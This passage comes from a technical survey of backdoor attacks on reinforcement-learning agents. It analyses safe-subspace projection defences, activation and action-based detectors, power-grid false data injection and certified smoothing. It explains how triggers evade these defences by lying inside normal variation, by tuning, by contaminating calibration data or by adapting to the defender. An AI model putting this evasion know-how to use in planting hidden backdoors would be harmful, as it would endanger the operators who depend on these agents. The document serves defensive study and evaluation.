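The argument from the Lipschitz premise applies again, with the perceived state s + f in place of s. The two projections of a vector differ by at most ‖Proj_E − Proj_En‖₂ times its length, and the average length is at most B, so

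V_f(π_E) − V_f(π_n) ≤ (LB/(1 − γ)²) · ‖Proj_E − Proj_En‖₂.

The norm on the right is the sine of the largest angle between E and E_n. Bharti and colleagues bound it using the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far eigenvectors can turn when the matrix changes slightly. Up to a constant factor, the sine is at most √d · ‖Σ_n − Σ‖₂/g, where g = λ_d − λ_{d+1} is the eigengap.

The eigengap appears because directions with nearly equal variance are hard to rank from a sample. If λ_d and λ_{d+1} were equal, a small error in the covariance could swap a safe direction for an unsafe one.

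For sub-Gaussian data and large n, the error in the covariance matrix is at most a constant times K²λ₁√((D + log(2/β))/n), with probability at least 1 − β. Substituting this and requiring the last bracket to be at most ε gives the number of clean samples:

n ≥ C d B² L² K⁴ λ₁² (D + log(2/β)) / (g² (1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

where C is a fixed constant whose value the paper does not give. With that many samples, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − β that

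V* − V_f(π_n) ≤ L√v/(1 − γ)² + ε.

In their abstract, Bharti and colleagues simplify the stated sample requirement to the order of D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). This leaves out several quantities that may be large or depend on D. If the defender keeps a fixed share of the directions, d grows in proportion to D, and the requirement grows as D².

The four clean points in the earlier example have covariance eigenvalues 8, 2 and 0. With d = 2, the eigengap is 2 and the factor dλ₁²/g² is 32. With d = 1, the eigengap is 6 and the factor is about 1.8, so the defender needs 18 times fewer samples if nothing else changes. But she then discards a variance of 2 instead of 0. Defenders often face this choice, because the variance remaining after the widest eigengap may not be negligible.

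The only random event in the proof is whether E_n is close to E, which depends on the clean samples and not on the trigger. If E_n is close, the guarantee holds for every trigger function that satisfies the premises, even if the attacker has seen E_n and adapts the trigger to everything that happens during play. The guarantee limits the total loss of value, but individual actions can still be wrong.

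### When the bound is informative

Bharti and colleagues do not put numbers into their bound, but simple arithmetic shows how demanding it is. With γ = 0.99, values run from 0 to 100, so a guarantee that the loss is at most 100 is empty. The first term is L√v × 10,000, so it has content only if

L√v < 0.01.

The attacker's aims restrict L from the other side. Suppose the trigger makes the policy switch from certainly taking the right action to certainly taking a wrong one. The action probabilities then differ by 2 in total, so L‖f‖ must be at least 2, which means L ≥ 2/‖f‖. Putting this into the condition gives

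‖f‖ > 200√v.

So the first term can be informative about a trigger that fully switches the action only if the trigger is more than 200 times as long as the typical discarded part of a clean state. The same calculation for other discount factors gives:

| γ | Largest possible value | L√v must be below | Trigger must be longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 20√v |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 200√v |
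| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 2,000√v |

The bound excludes nothing until the trigger reaches these lengths. To keep the first term to 10% of the largest possible value, the trigger would have to be ten times as long, or 2,000√v at γ = 0.99. Halving the bound, as described earlier, halves all of these lengths. A trigger that raises the probability of a wrong action by only 50 percentage points also needs half the length.

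The length condition is necessary but not sufficient. L is the policy's steepest response anywhere, and the attacker, who trains the policy, has no reason to keep L as small as her trigger allows. A user who has the network's weights could try to compute an upper limit on L from them, but the premises treat L as given.

In the mobile-network data, where inputs vary a little in every direction, the theorem covers only very long triggers. Uddin and colleagues also use γ = 0.99 here, and they report that the discarded variance falls from 42.5 with d = 4 to 0.69 with d = 80. Even with d = 80, the theorem applies only if the trigger is longer than 200 × √0.69 ≈ 166. That is about 13 times the length of a typical clean input, which has 160 entries of unit variance and so a length of about √160 ≈ 12.6. Projection may still work well against shorter triggers, but the theorem doesn't show that it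 does.

If the discarded directions have no variance, the first term is zero for any finite L, and the length of the trigger does not affect it. The theorem is therefore most useful when clean states lie exactly in a subspace and the attacker goes outside it. Bharti and colleagues chose experiments close to this case.

### Boxing and Breakout

The researchers took the attacker's role and trained backdoored policies for two Atari games by rewarding bad behaviour when the trigger was present. The Boxing policy reads eight bytes of the simulator's memory from each of the last four time steps and chooses among 18 actions. When the trigger sets one unused byte to 255, the agent walks up to its opponent and lets itself be hit without fighting back. The Breakout policy can move left, move right or stay still. The trigger square makes it stay still, and it soon loses its lives.

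| | Boxing | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Input entries, D | 32 | 28,224 |
| Directions kept, d | 24 | about 20,000 |
| Share of directions kept | 75% | about 71% |
| Clean samples, n | up to 24 | 2,048 to 36,864 |

The dimension d was the number of eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at least 10⁻¹⁰. The eigenvalues first dropped sharply after dimension 24 in Boxing and near dimension 20,000 in Breakout.

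They plotted the average returns, on scales from −60 to 60 for Boxing and 0 to 500 for Breakout, but did not tabulate them. In both games the backdoored policy did well in clean play and much worse when the trigger was present. With projection, the return under attack rose with the number of clean samples until it matched the policy's clean performance. Each average comes from only four trials of five episodes, but the recovery is clear in both games.

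The theorem does not explain this success, because it would require vastly more samples. Take γ = 0.99 and allow an estimation error of ε = 10, a tenth of the largest possible value. The factor 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) is then one million. If the trigger is present at every step, B is roughly ‖f‖ or more, and since L ≥ 2/‖f‖, the product BL is at least about 2. Let us make the generous assumption that K⁴λ₁²/g² and the unknown constant C both equal 1. For Boxing, with β = 5%, the requirement is

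24 × 4 × (32 + 3.7) × 1,000,000 ≈ 3.4 billion samples.

Bharti and colleagues needed no more than 24. For Breakout, the same formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁵, compared with the 36,864 in their largest run. The real requirement would be higher, because the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the eigengap, λ₁/g, is probably large. If that ratio were 1,000, the number would grow by a factor of a million.

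So few samples were enough in Boxing for a simpler reason. If clean states lie exactly in a 24-dimensional subspace, any 24 linearly independent states span it, and E_n equals E. In the same way, (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) determine the plane that contains all four points in the earlier example. The general bound has to cover data with a little variance in every direction, where a sample never determines the subspace exactly.

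In Boxing, a single sample is enough to remove the trigger. The unused byte is zero in every clean state, so it is zero in every direction computed from clean states, and projection always resets it to zero. The improvement with more samples must therefore come from preserving more of the clean state. With one sample, projection flattens every observation onto a line, which leaves the policy with little information about where its opponent is. The curve for Boxing therefore mostly measures how much clean experience the defender needs to keep projection from harming the policy.

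In Breakout, the loss of clean detail and any surviving part of the trigger could both contribute. Bharti and colleagues did not plot the projected policy in clean play, which would have separated the two effects.

A further experiment held n fixed, at 40 for Boxing and 32,768 for Breakout, and varied d. Returns under attack fell when d was too small, because the policy lost information it needed, and when d was too large, because the defender began to include directions from E⊥. When d = D, the projection changes nothing and the trigger passes through unchanged.

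Increasing d can only shrink the first term of the bound, but it also strengthens the assumption about the trigger, because the attacker must not use any direction in E. The theorem assumes that the defender knows the right d. In practice Bharti and colleagues recommend looking for a gap in the estimated eigenvalues, which works if the clean data have an obvious one.

### A safe subspace of 20,000 dimensions

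A short list of numbers could describe the paddle, the ball and the remaining bricks in Breakout. The game's safe subspace is still large because a subspace is flat, while the images of a moving object form a curved set. For example, one number describes the position of a single bright pixel in a row of 84, but the 84 possible images span 84 dimensions. The cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ then keeps almost every direction of observed movement.

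Keeping so many directions helps with the first term of the bound. At most 10⁻¹⁰ of variance remains in each of the roughly 8,200 discarded directions, so √v is below about 0.0009 in the sample. By the earlier condition, the first term is informative if L is below about 11. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the trigger turns 36 black pixels white in one frame, its length is 6, and L must be at least 1/3. The first term could therefore be informative, although Bharti and colleagues do not report L. But keeping so many directions also makes d large and the eigengap small, and both increase the number of samples needed to control the second term.

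It also means the defence needs a lot of data, a requirement that does not depend on the theorem. An estimate from n states has at most n directions with positive variance, so the defender needs at least 20,000 clean states to find a subspace of that size. At one state per episode, this means 20,000 episodes, which is too many for a short trial. Bharti and colleagues found that about twice as many correlated states also worked, so several states can come from the same episode.

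A full projection matrix for Breakout has nearly 800 million entries and takes up about 3.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. Applying it requires one multiplication per entry at every step of the game. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* reports that rerunning the defence on Breakout took several days, longer than training the agent.

How much of a trigger the defence can remove depends mostly on the size of E. If an attacker chose a trigger's direction at random, projection onto 20,000 of 28,224 dimensions would leave about √0.71, or 84%, of its length, and in Boxing it would leave 87%. Projection removed the square in Breakout because the attackers had placed it in or near a place where clean images hardly vary. Bharti and colleagues show a projected image from which the square has disappeared, but they do not report what fraction of the square's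 energy lies in E⊥.

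## Attacks inside the directions of normal variation

A defence that examines only the part of an input outside a subspace cannot detect or remove a change inside that subspace. Computer scientists described an exact version of this problem for power grids in 2009, long before anyone named the subspace trigger assumption.

### False readings in a power grid

The control centre of a power grid cannot measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the state of the grid from meter readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use a common linear approximation,

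z = Hx + e.

Here x contains n unknown state variables (the voltage angles at the grid's connection points, called buses), z contains m meter readings, and e contains the meters' errors. The grid's layout and line impedances determine the matrix H. There are more readings than unknowns, which helps the control centre detect faulty meters. The control centre finds the best-fitting state x̂ by least squares and raises an alarm if the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖₂ exceeds a threshold τ.

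Suppose an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is any vector of n numbers. The readings are now H(x + c) + e, which is exactly what the same meters would report if the state were x + c. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

the same as before. The control centre cannot detect the attack with this test, however large c is.

For example, suppose three equally accurate sensors measure one quantity and each reads 10. H is then a column of three ones, and the least-squares estimate is the average reading.

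| Added to the readings | New readings | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (10, 10, 10) | 10 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 2) | (12, 12, 12) | 12 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (12, 10, 10) | 10.67 | 1.63 |

Least squares projects the readings onto the subspace spanned by the columns of H, and the residual is the length of the component orthogonal to it. Relative to this subspace, the E⊥ energy fraction is 0 for (2, 2, 2) and about 0.82 for (2, 0, 0). The control centre has an advantage over the user of a downloaded policy because it knows the subspace from physics instead of having to estimate it, but even exact knowledge does not help it detect an attack that stays inside the subspace.

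The attacker does have to control the right meters. Each meter she can't alter adds one equation, because its entry of Hc must be zero, and c has n unknowns. If there are fewer equations than unknowns, a nonzero solution exists, so any m − n + 1 compromised meters are enough. That is all three sensors in the example, and more than 800 of the 1,122 meters in the largest grid that Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated, which has 300 buses.

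An attacker who can choose her meters needs far fewer, because most entries of H are zero. For example, if a bus has only one line, its voltage angle affects only the power readings at the bus and its neighbour and the flow readings on that line. In the test grids, four well-chosen meters were enough for an undetectable attack, and a search on an ordinary computer found such a set for the 300-bus grid in about 110 milliseconds. To put a chosen error into one chosen state variable, the attacker needed 10 meters in most cases. With a random 30% of the meters, she could construct some undetectable attack about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid and about 10% of the time in a 118-bus grid.

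In a longer version with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) describe the practical obstacles. H changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations, and an experienced operator might find the false state implausible. The linear model also becomes less accurate in large grids, so an attack computed from it may have limited effect there. But the attack doesn't have to be exact. If the attacker adds Hc + r, the residual grows by at most the length of r when the meters are equally accurate, so a small error can stay within the control centre's tolerance for noise.

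### Limiting the number of compromised sensors

The defender can recover a guarantee by making an assumption about which sensors the attacker controls. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) characterises how many attacks a linear system can withstand. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) gives a condition that one can check sensor by sensor. The attacker in the second paper controls at most s sensors and can change their readings by any amount at any time, but the set of compromised sensors stays the same. The defender knows the system's dynamics and collects readings over several time steps. She then looks for a state consistent with the readings from all but at most s sensors.

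This search has a unique answer exactly when the system remains observable after losing any 2s sensors, meaning that the remaining readings over time still determine the state. The number is 2s because two states that explain the readings may each require the defender to reject a different set of up to s sensors. The other sensors are consistent with both states, so if their readings determine the state, the two states must be the same.

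In the three-sensor example, the condition holds for s = 1 because any single sensor determines the quantity. If the readings are (12, 10, 10) and at most one sensor is compromised, the true value must be 10. If two sensors are compromised and the readings are (12, 12, 10), the same rule gives the wrong answer, 12. The defender can still detect that attack because the readings disagree. Detection requires only that the system remain observable after any s sensors are removed, because an undetectable attack must equal Hc and be zero on every honest sensor. No system can correct an attack that controls half or more of its sensors.

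The 300-bus grid has little protection by this standard. Removing the four meters in the attack above leaves part of the state undetermined, so the defender can be sure of correcting at most one compromised meter from a single set of readings. She can improve this by guarding some meters or installing more, which makes the premise more useful than one about the direction of the attack. However, checking the condition requires testing every set of 2s sensors, and Shoukry and Tabuada also assume linear dynamics and noise-free readings from uncompromised sensors. A policy that plays a game from pixels has no known matrix H, and an attacker who intercepts its video feed can change every pixel.

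### A missing tile in Breakout

For such a policy, the equivalent of adding Hc is to build a trigger from changes that occur in ordinary play. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, by Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, tests this on Breakout, where the ball knocks tiles out of a wall. The trigger is a single missing tile, which looks normal but is practically impossible at that point under the game's mechanics. The experimenters otherwise followed Bharti and colleagues' attack, presenting the trigger at regular intervals during training and rewarding the agent for responding with unsafe behaviour.

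They then applied the safe-subspace projection to this trigger and to the earlier white square. The projection erased the square, and the agent's return rose slightly above its clean level. It did not remove the missing tile, and the return did not recover with any number of clean samples they tried. They also varied the dimension d, using 32,768 samples. Keeping 20,000 directions had restored the agent's play with the white square, but no value up to about 28,000 made a substantial difference with the missing tile. There was a small improvement above 25,000, where the projection keeps nearly all of the 28,224 directions. The projection is unlikely to be removing more of the trigger there, so the improvement more plausibly comes from noise or better preservation of clean detail.

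An example with two tiles shows why projection fails. Suppose the ball always has to break the front tile before it can reach the one behind. Each image is a pair of numbers, front tile first, with 1 for a tile that is present and 0 for one that is missing. Clean play produces (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the attacker shows the agent (1, 0). The three clean points do not lie on one line, so E is the whole plane and projection returns (1, 0) unchanged. E includes this image, even though it never occurs in clean play, because a subspace contains every linear combination of the changes that do occur.

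Discarding a direction doesn't help much here. The clean points vary most along (1, 1) and least along (1, −1). If the defender keeps only the (1, 1) direction, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both project to the average clean state, (1/3, 2/3). The agent can no longer recognise the trigger, but only because it can't distinguish the trigger from an ordinary stage of the game.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, found another way to evade the safe-subspace projection in Atari games. They tuned the trigger pattern to maximize the mutual information between the gradients of the policy's learning objective with and without the trigger, so the backdoor relies on much the same features as the game itself. In Breakout, the trigger appeared in fewer than 1% of the frames, and the agent still lost about 85% of its performance. They report that neither Neural Cleanse nor the projection stopped the attack,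 but they give no returns for this test.

Cui and colleagues attribute the failure of the projection to the trigger's small size. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because projection removes anything in E⊥ regardless of its length. More likely, tuning the trigger to the features the game requires moved much of it into E. They also prove that a suitable backdoored policy exists if triggered states never occur in the clean environment. The state (1, 0) in the two-tile example meets that condition but lies entirely in E.

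### When projection damages clean play

A trigger outside E can also defeat a defender. Yu and colleagues tested the projection on Atari agents with small corner patches as triggers, and averaged the return over 1,000 episodes.

| Game | Clean, no defence | Clean, projected | Triggered, no defence | Triggered, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
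| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 141 | 825 |

The projected agents did about as well with the trigger as without it, or better, so projection seems to have removed most of the trigger's effect. But it also reduced their clean return by 46% to 61%. Bharti and colleagues found near-complete recovery in Breakout, and the amount of clean data may explain the difference. In a related timing test, Yu and colleagues estimated the subspace from 10 episodes of at most 2,000 steps. That gives no more than 20,000 states, many of them nearly identical, for a subspace that needs about 20,000 dimensions. If they used the same amount here, the estimate of E must have lacked many directions that the agent needed. In the timing test, projection also increased the time for 1,000 episodes from about 14 minutes to 1.29 hours.

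### Triggers in mobile-network measurements

Uddin and colleagues provide the only direct comparison between triggers that satisfy the subspace trigger assumption and those that do not. Their controller chooses between a normal action and a harmful one based on a 160-entry window of measurements. They trained it on recorded network data and estimated E with d = 20 from 2,048 clean windows. The trigger starts from an operation that makes service look worse by lowering data rates and raising error rates.

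They adapted four published attacks that differ in how the attacker plants and uses the backdoor. TrojDRL presents the trigger at every step of an affected episode, while SleeperNets presents it during one continuous stretch. Their version of BadRL presents it only at the steps where the choice of action matters most. Q-Incept inserts invented experiences into the memory the controller learns from.

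In the main experiment, Uddin and colleagues projected every trigger onto E⊥ when training and testing the backdoor. The defence then recovered 100% of the lost return for all four attacks, where recovery is the gain from the defence divided by the loss from the attack. This result mostly follows from the algebra, and the only open question is whether the controller acts well on projected clean inputs.

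The task is a weak test of that question. Each harmful action incurs a fixed penalty, and the controller has no reason to choose one in normal operation. At the largest penalty, 0.12 per step, the total over 50 discounted steps is about 4.7, which accounts for nearly all of the attacked return of −4.91. A controller that ignored its measurements and always chose the normal action would therefore also score about 100%. This may be why eight clean windows were enough for full recovery, even though they determine at most seven directions after centring and the subspace is supposed to have 20.

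The second experiment used the triggers as they were, without projecting them onto E⊥ first.

| Attack | Return under attack | η | Recovery by projection | Recovery by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | −2.21 | 0.985 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SleeperNets | −4.65 | 0.674 | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | −4.65 | 0.452 | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | −4.79 | 0.360 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Projection failed almost completely against the two attacks with the lowest η and mostly failed against SleeperNets. Because η is a ratio of lengths, about 74% of the SleeperNets trigger remains after projection, so the recovery of only 22% is unsurprising.

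Uddin and colleagues conclude that η alone predicts recovery. Recovery does rise with η across the four attacks, but a random ordering would match this pattern one time in 24, and the attacks differ in more than η. BadRL, the only attack the defense succeeded against, was also the weakest and used a sparse patch. There are no measurements for η between 0.674 and 0.985, where recovery rises from 22% to 100%, so a defender cannot tell from these results whether an η of 0.9 is safe. Another comparison in the paper gives a different recovery for SleeperNets, 7.5%, in what appears to be the same test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

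The success against BadRL is consistent with Cui and colleagues' result in Atari, because the mobile-network version of BadRL keeps their rule for when to attack but replaces their tuned trigger with degraded measurements.

### Why the residual can fall

Uddin and colleagues also use the dropped part of the input as an alarm, much as a power-grid control centre does. Their detector flags a window if its distance from its projection (the residual) exceeds the 99th percentile for clean windows. They scored the detector by the probability that a random triggered window has a larger residual than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was at least 0.98 for triggers in E⊥, but 0.53, 0.52 and 0.62 for the unrestricted versions of TrojDRL, Q-Incept and SleeperNets, respectively.

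For TrojDRL, triggered windows even had a smaller average residual than clean ones. This can happen because the change depends on the window, so it can cancel some of the residual that clean measurements always have. Suppose a clean window is (3, 1, 0.4) and E is the plane of the first two coordinates. An attacker who halves every entry submits (1.5, 0.5, 0.2). The part in E moves a long way, while the residual falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Reducing a data rate probably works similarly, by shifting the general level, which varies a lot in normal operation, and shrinking the fast fluctuations that make up much of the residual.

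A small neural network separated clean from triggered windows perfectly for all four attacks, using physical consistency checks and ratios between channels. The triggers therefore leave evidence that the residual doesn't capture. But the network learned from both clean and triggered windows, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered windows to train it on.

### Contaminated calibration data

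The guarantee for the safe-subspace defence requires clean data. Uddin and colleagues tested the defence with triggers in 10% of the calibration windows, and recovery for the unrestricted BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to 0%. A trigger that is present in only some windows adds variance along its direction. A fixed trigger of length ℓ in 10% of the windows adds 0.1 × 0.9 × ℓ² = 0.09ℓ².

Even a fairly short trigger could get into E this way. By Uddin and colleagues' figures, the clean directions after the fourth have a total variance of 42.5, so the 20th largest eigenvalue is at most 42.5/16, or about 2.7. A fixed trigger in E⊥ would add more variance than that at a length of about 5.4, which is less than half the length of a typical clean window. The defender would then keep the attacker's direction as one of the 20 she treats as safe.

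The other results are harder to explain. Contamination raised recovery for Q-Incept from 0% to 33%, but recovery for triggers projected onto E⊥ remained full. For the projected triggers, the average angle between the clean and contaminated subspaces was about 79°, compared with a little over 70° for two typical random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 160-dimensional space. A contaminated subspace that far from E can hardly preserve the clean information, so the full recovery again suggests that the controller needed very little of it.

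### Replacing the subspace with a curved set

In the same tests, Uddin and colleagues tried an autoencoder that compresses each window to 24 numbers and rebuilds it for the controller to act on. They trained it only on clean windows, which it learned to restore from corrupted copies. Against the unrestricted triggers, it recovered between 94.7% and 100% of the lost return. Applying the linear projection afterwards made little difference (93.8% to 100%).

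An autoencoder with a 24-number code has only slightly more dimensions than a 20-dimensional subspace, but it can learn which combinations of values occur together. In the earlier example of clean data on a circle, projection leaves the point (2, 0, 0) unchanged, while an autoencoder can learn to return (1, 0, 0). In the two-tile game, it could learn to replace (1, 0) with one of the three states it has seen.

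The experiment shows that clean data can be enough to remove some triggers inside E, but the recovery figures are probably higher than they would be on a harder task. Even an autoencoder that returned the same typical window every time might have made the controller choose the normal action. The value bound for projection does not apply to the autoencoder, because the proof depends on the linear step that deletes E⊥. There is also no reason to expect an autoencoder to remove a trigger that resembles a genuine but rare condition, such as an unusual pattern of congestion.

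None of these tests includes an attacker who adapts to the defence. Such an attacker could collect clean measurements, estimate E from them, and project her trigger onto E instead of E⊥, which would give η close to 0. Against the autoencoder, she could train the backdoor on windows passed through a similar autoencoder, so that it responds to whatever remains of the trigger. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses subspaces differently, hiding triggers in the least sensitive subspaces of the agent's states, and reports nearly 100% success in 12 Atari games.

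### Looking for the backdoor inside the agent

A defender can look for unusual activity in the policy's network instead of cleaning the input. Vyas and colleagues tested this in a small grid world, rather than Breakout, where the agent has to cross a barrier of lava. The lava squares change position between episodes, and the trigger is an arrangement of them in a cross. The backdoored agent walked into the lava when the cross was in view. It succeeded in about 95% of episodes without the cross, the same as an agent with no backdoor.

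The detector needs only clean episodes for its reference values. The experimenters recorded the range of activation for each of 64 neurons over 10,000 such episodes. They counted how many activations in a new episode fell below the 2nd or above the 98th percentile, and flagged the episode if the count passed a threshold. The best version detected 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of triggers found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.94. The paper gives the best area under the detection curve as 0.96 in its introduction and 0.98 in its results.

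These scores come from roughly equal numbers of clean and triggered episodes, so a defender would see many more false alarms than they suggest. If the attacker used the trigger in one episode out of 1,000, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms for each real one. The experimenters also compared nine versions of the detector at 80 thresholds, but a defender without triggered episodes couldn't find the best one this way. The detector needs access to the network's neurons, unlike the projection, and it hands control to a fallback instead of restoring the agent's performance. The attacker in this test didn't try to keep the activations normal, although she controls the training and could penalise unusual ones.

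### Watching the agent's actions

BehaviorGuard, the defence that Yu and colleagues propose, looks only at the policy's action probabilities. It first records the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of the probability of each action k during clean play. At each later step it computes

½ Σ_k ((p_k − μ_k)/σ_k)²,

where p_k is the current probability. The score is high when the policy favours actions that it rarely favours in clean play. If the score stays above the 95th percentile of its clean values for five steps in a row, the defence starts to override the policy. With probability ½ at each step, it substitutes the most common action from clean play at the same point in time.

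In the four Atari games, this brought triggered agents to between 99.6% and 116% of their original clean return, with almost no loss in clean play. It also worked against triggers made up of an opponent's moves, which projection cannot address. This success is somewhat surprising because the substitute action depends on the time step and not on what is happening in the game.

The defence replaces the assumption about where triggers lie with one about how backdoored policies behave. Yu and colleagues argue that, whatever the trigger, a backdoor causes a persistent shift in the action probabilities that is visible even when the trigger is absent. They observed this shift in policies from several existing attacks, but an attacker does not have to produce it. The attacker in Bharti and colleagues' theorem publishes a policy that matches the optimal one in every clean state, so its clean behaviour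 has no shift. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimise the shift to future work, and acknowledge that the clean reference values may need updating when the policy or its opponents change.

The five-step rule creates another gap, because an attacker who shows the trigger for four steps at a time, with normal play in between, may never set off the correction. In Bharti and colleagues' toy example, a single triggered step reduced the value from 99 to 1.

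## What can be certified for a classifier that projects its input

The value bound for controllers depends on the policy's Lipschitz constant, which the attacker can make as large as she likes. A defender of a classifier can avoid relying on this constant by adding random noise to the input. This method, randomized smoothing, gives each input its own certificate, a proof that the predicted label stays the same under every perturbation in a stated set. Projecting the input as well makes the set much larger, but only in the directions the projection removes.

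### From votes to a radius

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start with any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To find g(x), add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of x. The label g(x) is the one that f is most likely to give the result. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them:

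1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies of x and note the most common label, A.
2. Classify a much larger batch of new copies and count the votes for A.
3. Use the count to compute a lower confidence limit p on the probability of A.
4. If p is above ½, return A with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8413, then Φ⁻¹(p) = 1 and R = 0.5. Defenders commonly choose a confidence limit that is wrong for at most one input in 1,000.

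To see why no δ shorter than R can change the label, consider the worst possible base classifier. Among all classifiers that give A with probability p around x, the one that loses the most votes when the attacker adds δ has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof assumes nothing about f, so it holds even if an attacker trained f.

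Cohen and colleagues also prove that a defender cannot certify a larger set without knowing something about f beyond its vote probabilities at x. For every δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote probabilities at x but a different smoothed label at x + δ.

On ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, their smoothed classifiers were certifiably correct within an l2 radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, and within a radius of 3 for 12%. An l2 change of size 1 is enough to move one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by about 3% of that range each. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy on clean images, which was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

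The procedure also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second network to predict the vote, puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images at over 1,500 GPU-hours, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each. Using fewer copies lowers the maximum radius that can be certified. Even if the classifier labels every copy A, the radius cannot exceed about 1.8σ with 200 copies or 3.8σ with 100,000.

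### The ball becomes a cylinder

Now suppose that the classifier first projects its input onto a subspace E of dimension d, then adds noise within E. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) call this *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*. The usual procedure gives a radius R around Proj_E(x). Because projection is linear, an attack moves the projected input by exactly Proj_E(δ), and the label stays the same whenever

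‖Proj_E(δ)‖₂ < R.

The part of δ in E⊥ can have any length, so the certified set is a d-dimensional ball of radius R extended without limit along the other D − d directions. For example, if D = 3 and E is a horizontal plane, the set is a vertical cylinder of radius R and infinite height. The set contains the ordinary ball of radius R because projection never makes a vector longer. This is consistent with the limit Cohen and colleagues proved, since the defender now knows that the classifier ignores E⊥.

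In terms of the E⊥ energy fraction, the condition is ‖δ‖₂√(1 − η²) < R. The following table is calculated from this condition for R = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 2. Uddin and colleagues measured the two middle values of η for triggers in mobile-network data, but they did not compute certificates.

| η | Length left in E | Certified? | Certified for lengths below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | no limit |
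| 0.985 | 0.35 | yes | 2.90 |
| 0.674 | 1.48 | no | 0.68 |
| 0 | 2 | no | 0.50 |

Where the answer is "no", the attack may still fail, but the defender has no proof that it will.

This certificate does not require the subspace trigger assumption. If the assumption holds, the certificate covers triggers of every length, and if it nearly holds, the certificate covers triggers up to some finite length. The proof works for any subspace the defender fixes in advance, so she doesn't need an accurate estimate of the true safe subspace. Whatever part of a trigger falls inside the chosen subspace counts against R.

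The projection does have to be the same for every input. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that a fixed projection after the noise preserves the certificate, but discarding some of the noisy copies can invalidate it. In the paper's example, the input is a single number, σ = 1, and the defender keeps only the copies that the classifier labels with more than 90% confidence, which are those below −1 or above 1. At the input −0.1, about 58% of the remaining copies get the left-hand label. The usual formula then gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The error comes from ignoring the discarded copies. Calculating each label's share of all copies, and using the version of the formula for the top two labels, gives the correct radius of 0.1.

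Khilji and colleagues also point out that if a learned map processes the input before noise is added, the defender has to prove how far an attack can move the map's output. In the mobile-network tests, an autoencoder recovered more of the controller's return than projection did, but a defender would need such a proof to certify it this way. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level σ depend on the input, but the certificate is valid only if σ is constant throughout the certified region.

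### More noise for the same damage

Projection also allows a larger R. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that R is proportional to σ, while the harm to accuracy depends on how much noise reaches the network. Noise in all D directions has a typical length of σ√D, which falls to σ√d after projection onto d directions. The defender can therefore multiply σ by √(D/d) without increasing the total noise that reaches the network.

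The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and kept the top 200 principal components of each colour channel, which has 1,024 entries. The formula would allow 2.26 times as much noise in each direction, but half that factor worked best. This made σ only about 13% larger than in the comparison method, while the noise vector that reached the network was half as long.

Awasthi and colleagues' baseline was a smoothed classifier without projection, trained on adversarial examples with Salman and colleagues' method. When certified accuracy at radius 1 on CIFAR-10 had to be at least 35%, the baseline classified about 50% of clean images correctly, and the projected classifier about 65%. The baseline did better at very small radii because projection removes some useful detail. Awasthi and colleagues report only the radius of the ball, so their improvement does not depend on any directions outside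 E.

They also use projection to improve l∞ certificates. An l∞ budget of ε allows a perturbation of length ε√D, so an l2 radius of R normally guarantees an l∞ radius of only R/√D. For a classifier that projects, only the length inside E matters, so the defender can divide by

κ = the largest ‖Proj_E(z)‖₂ over all z whose entries are between −1 and 1.

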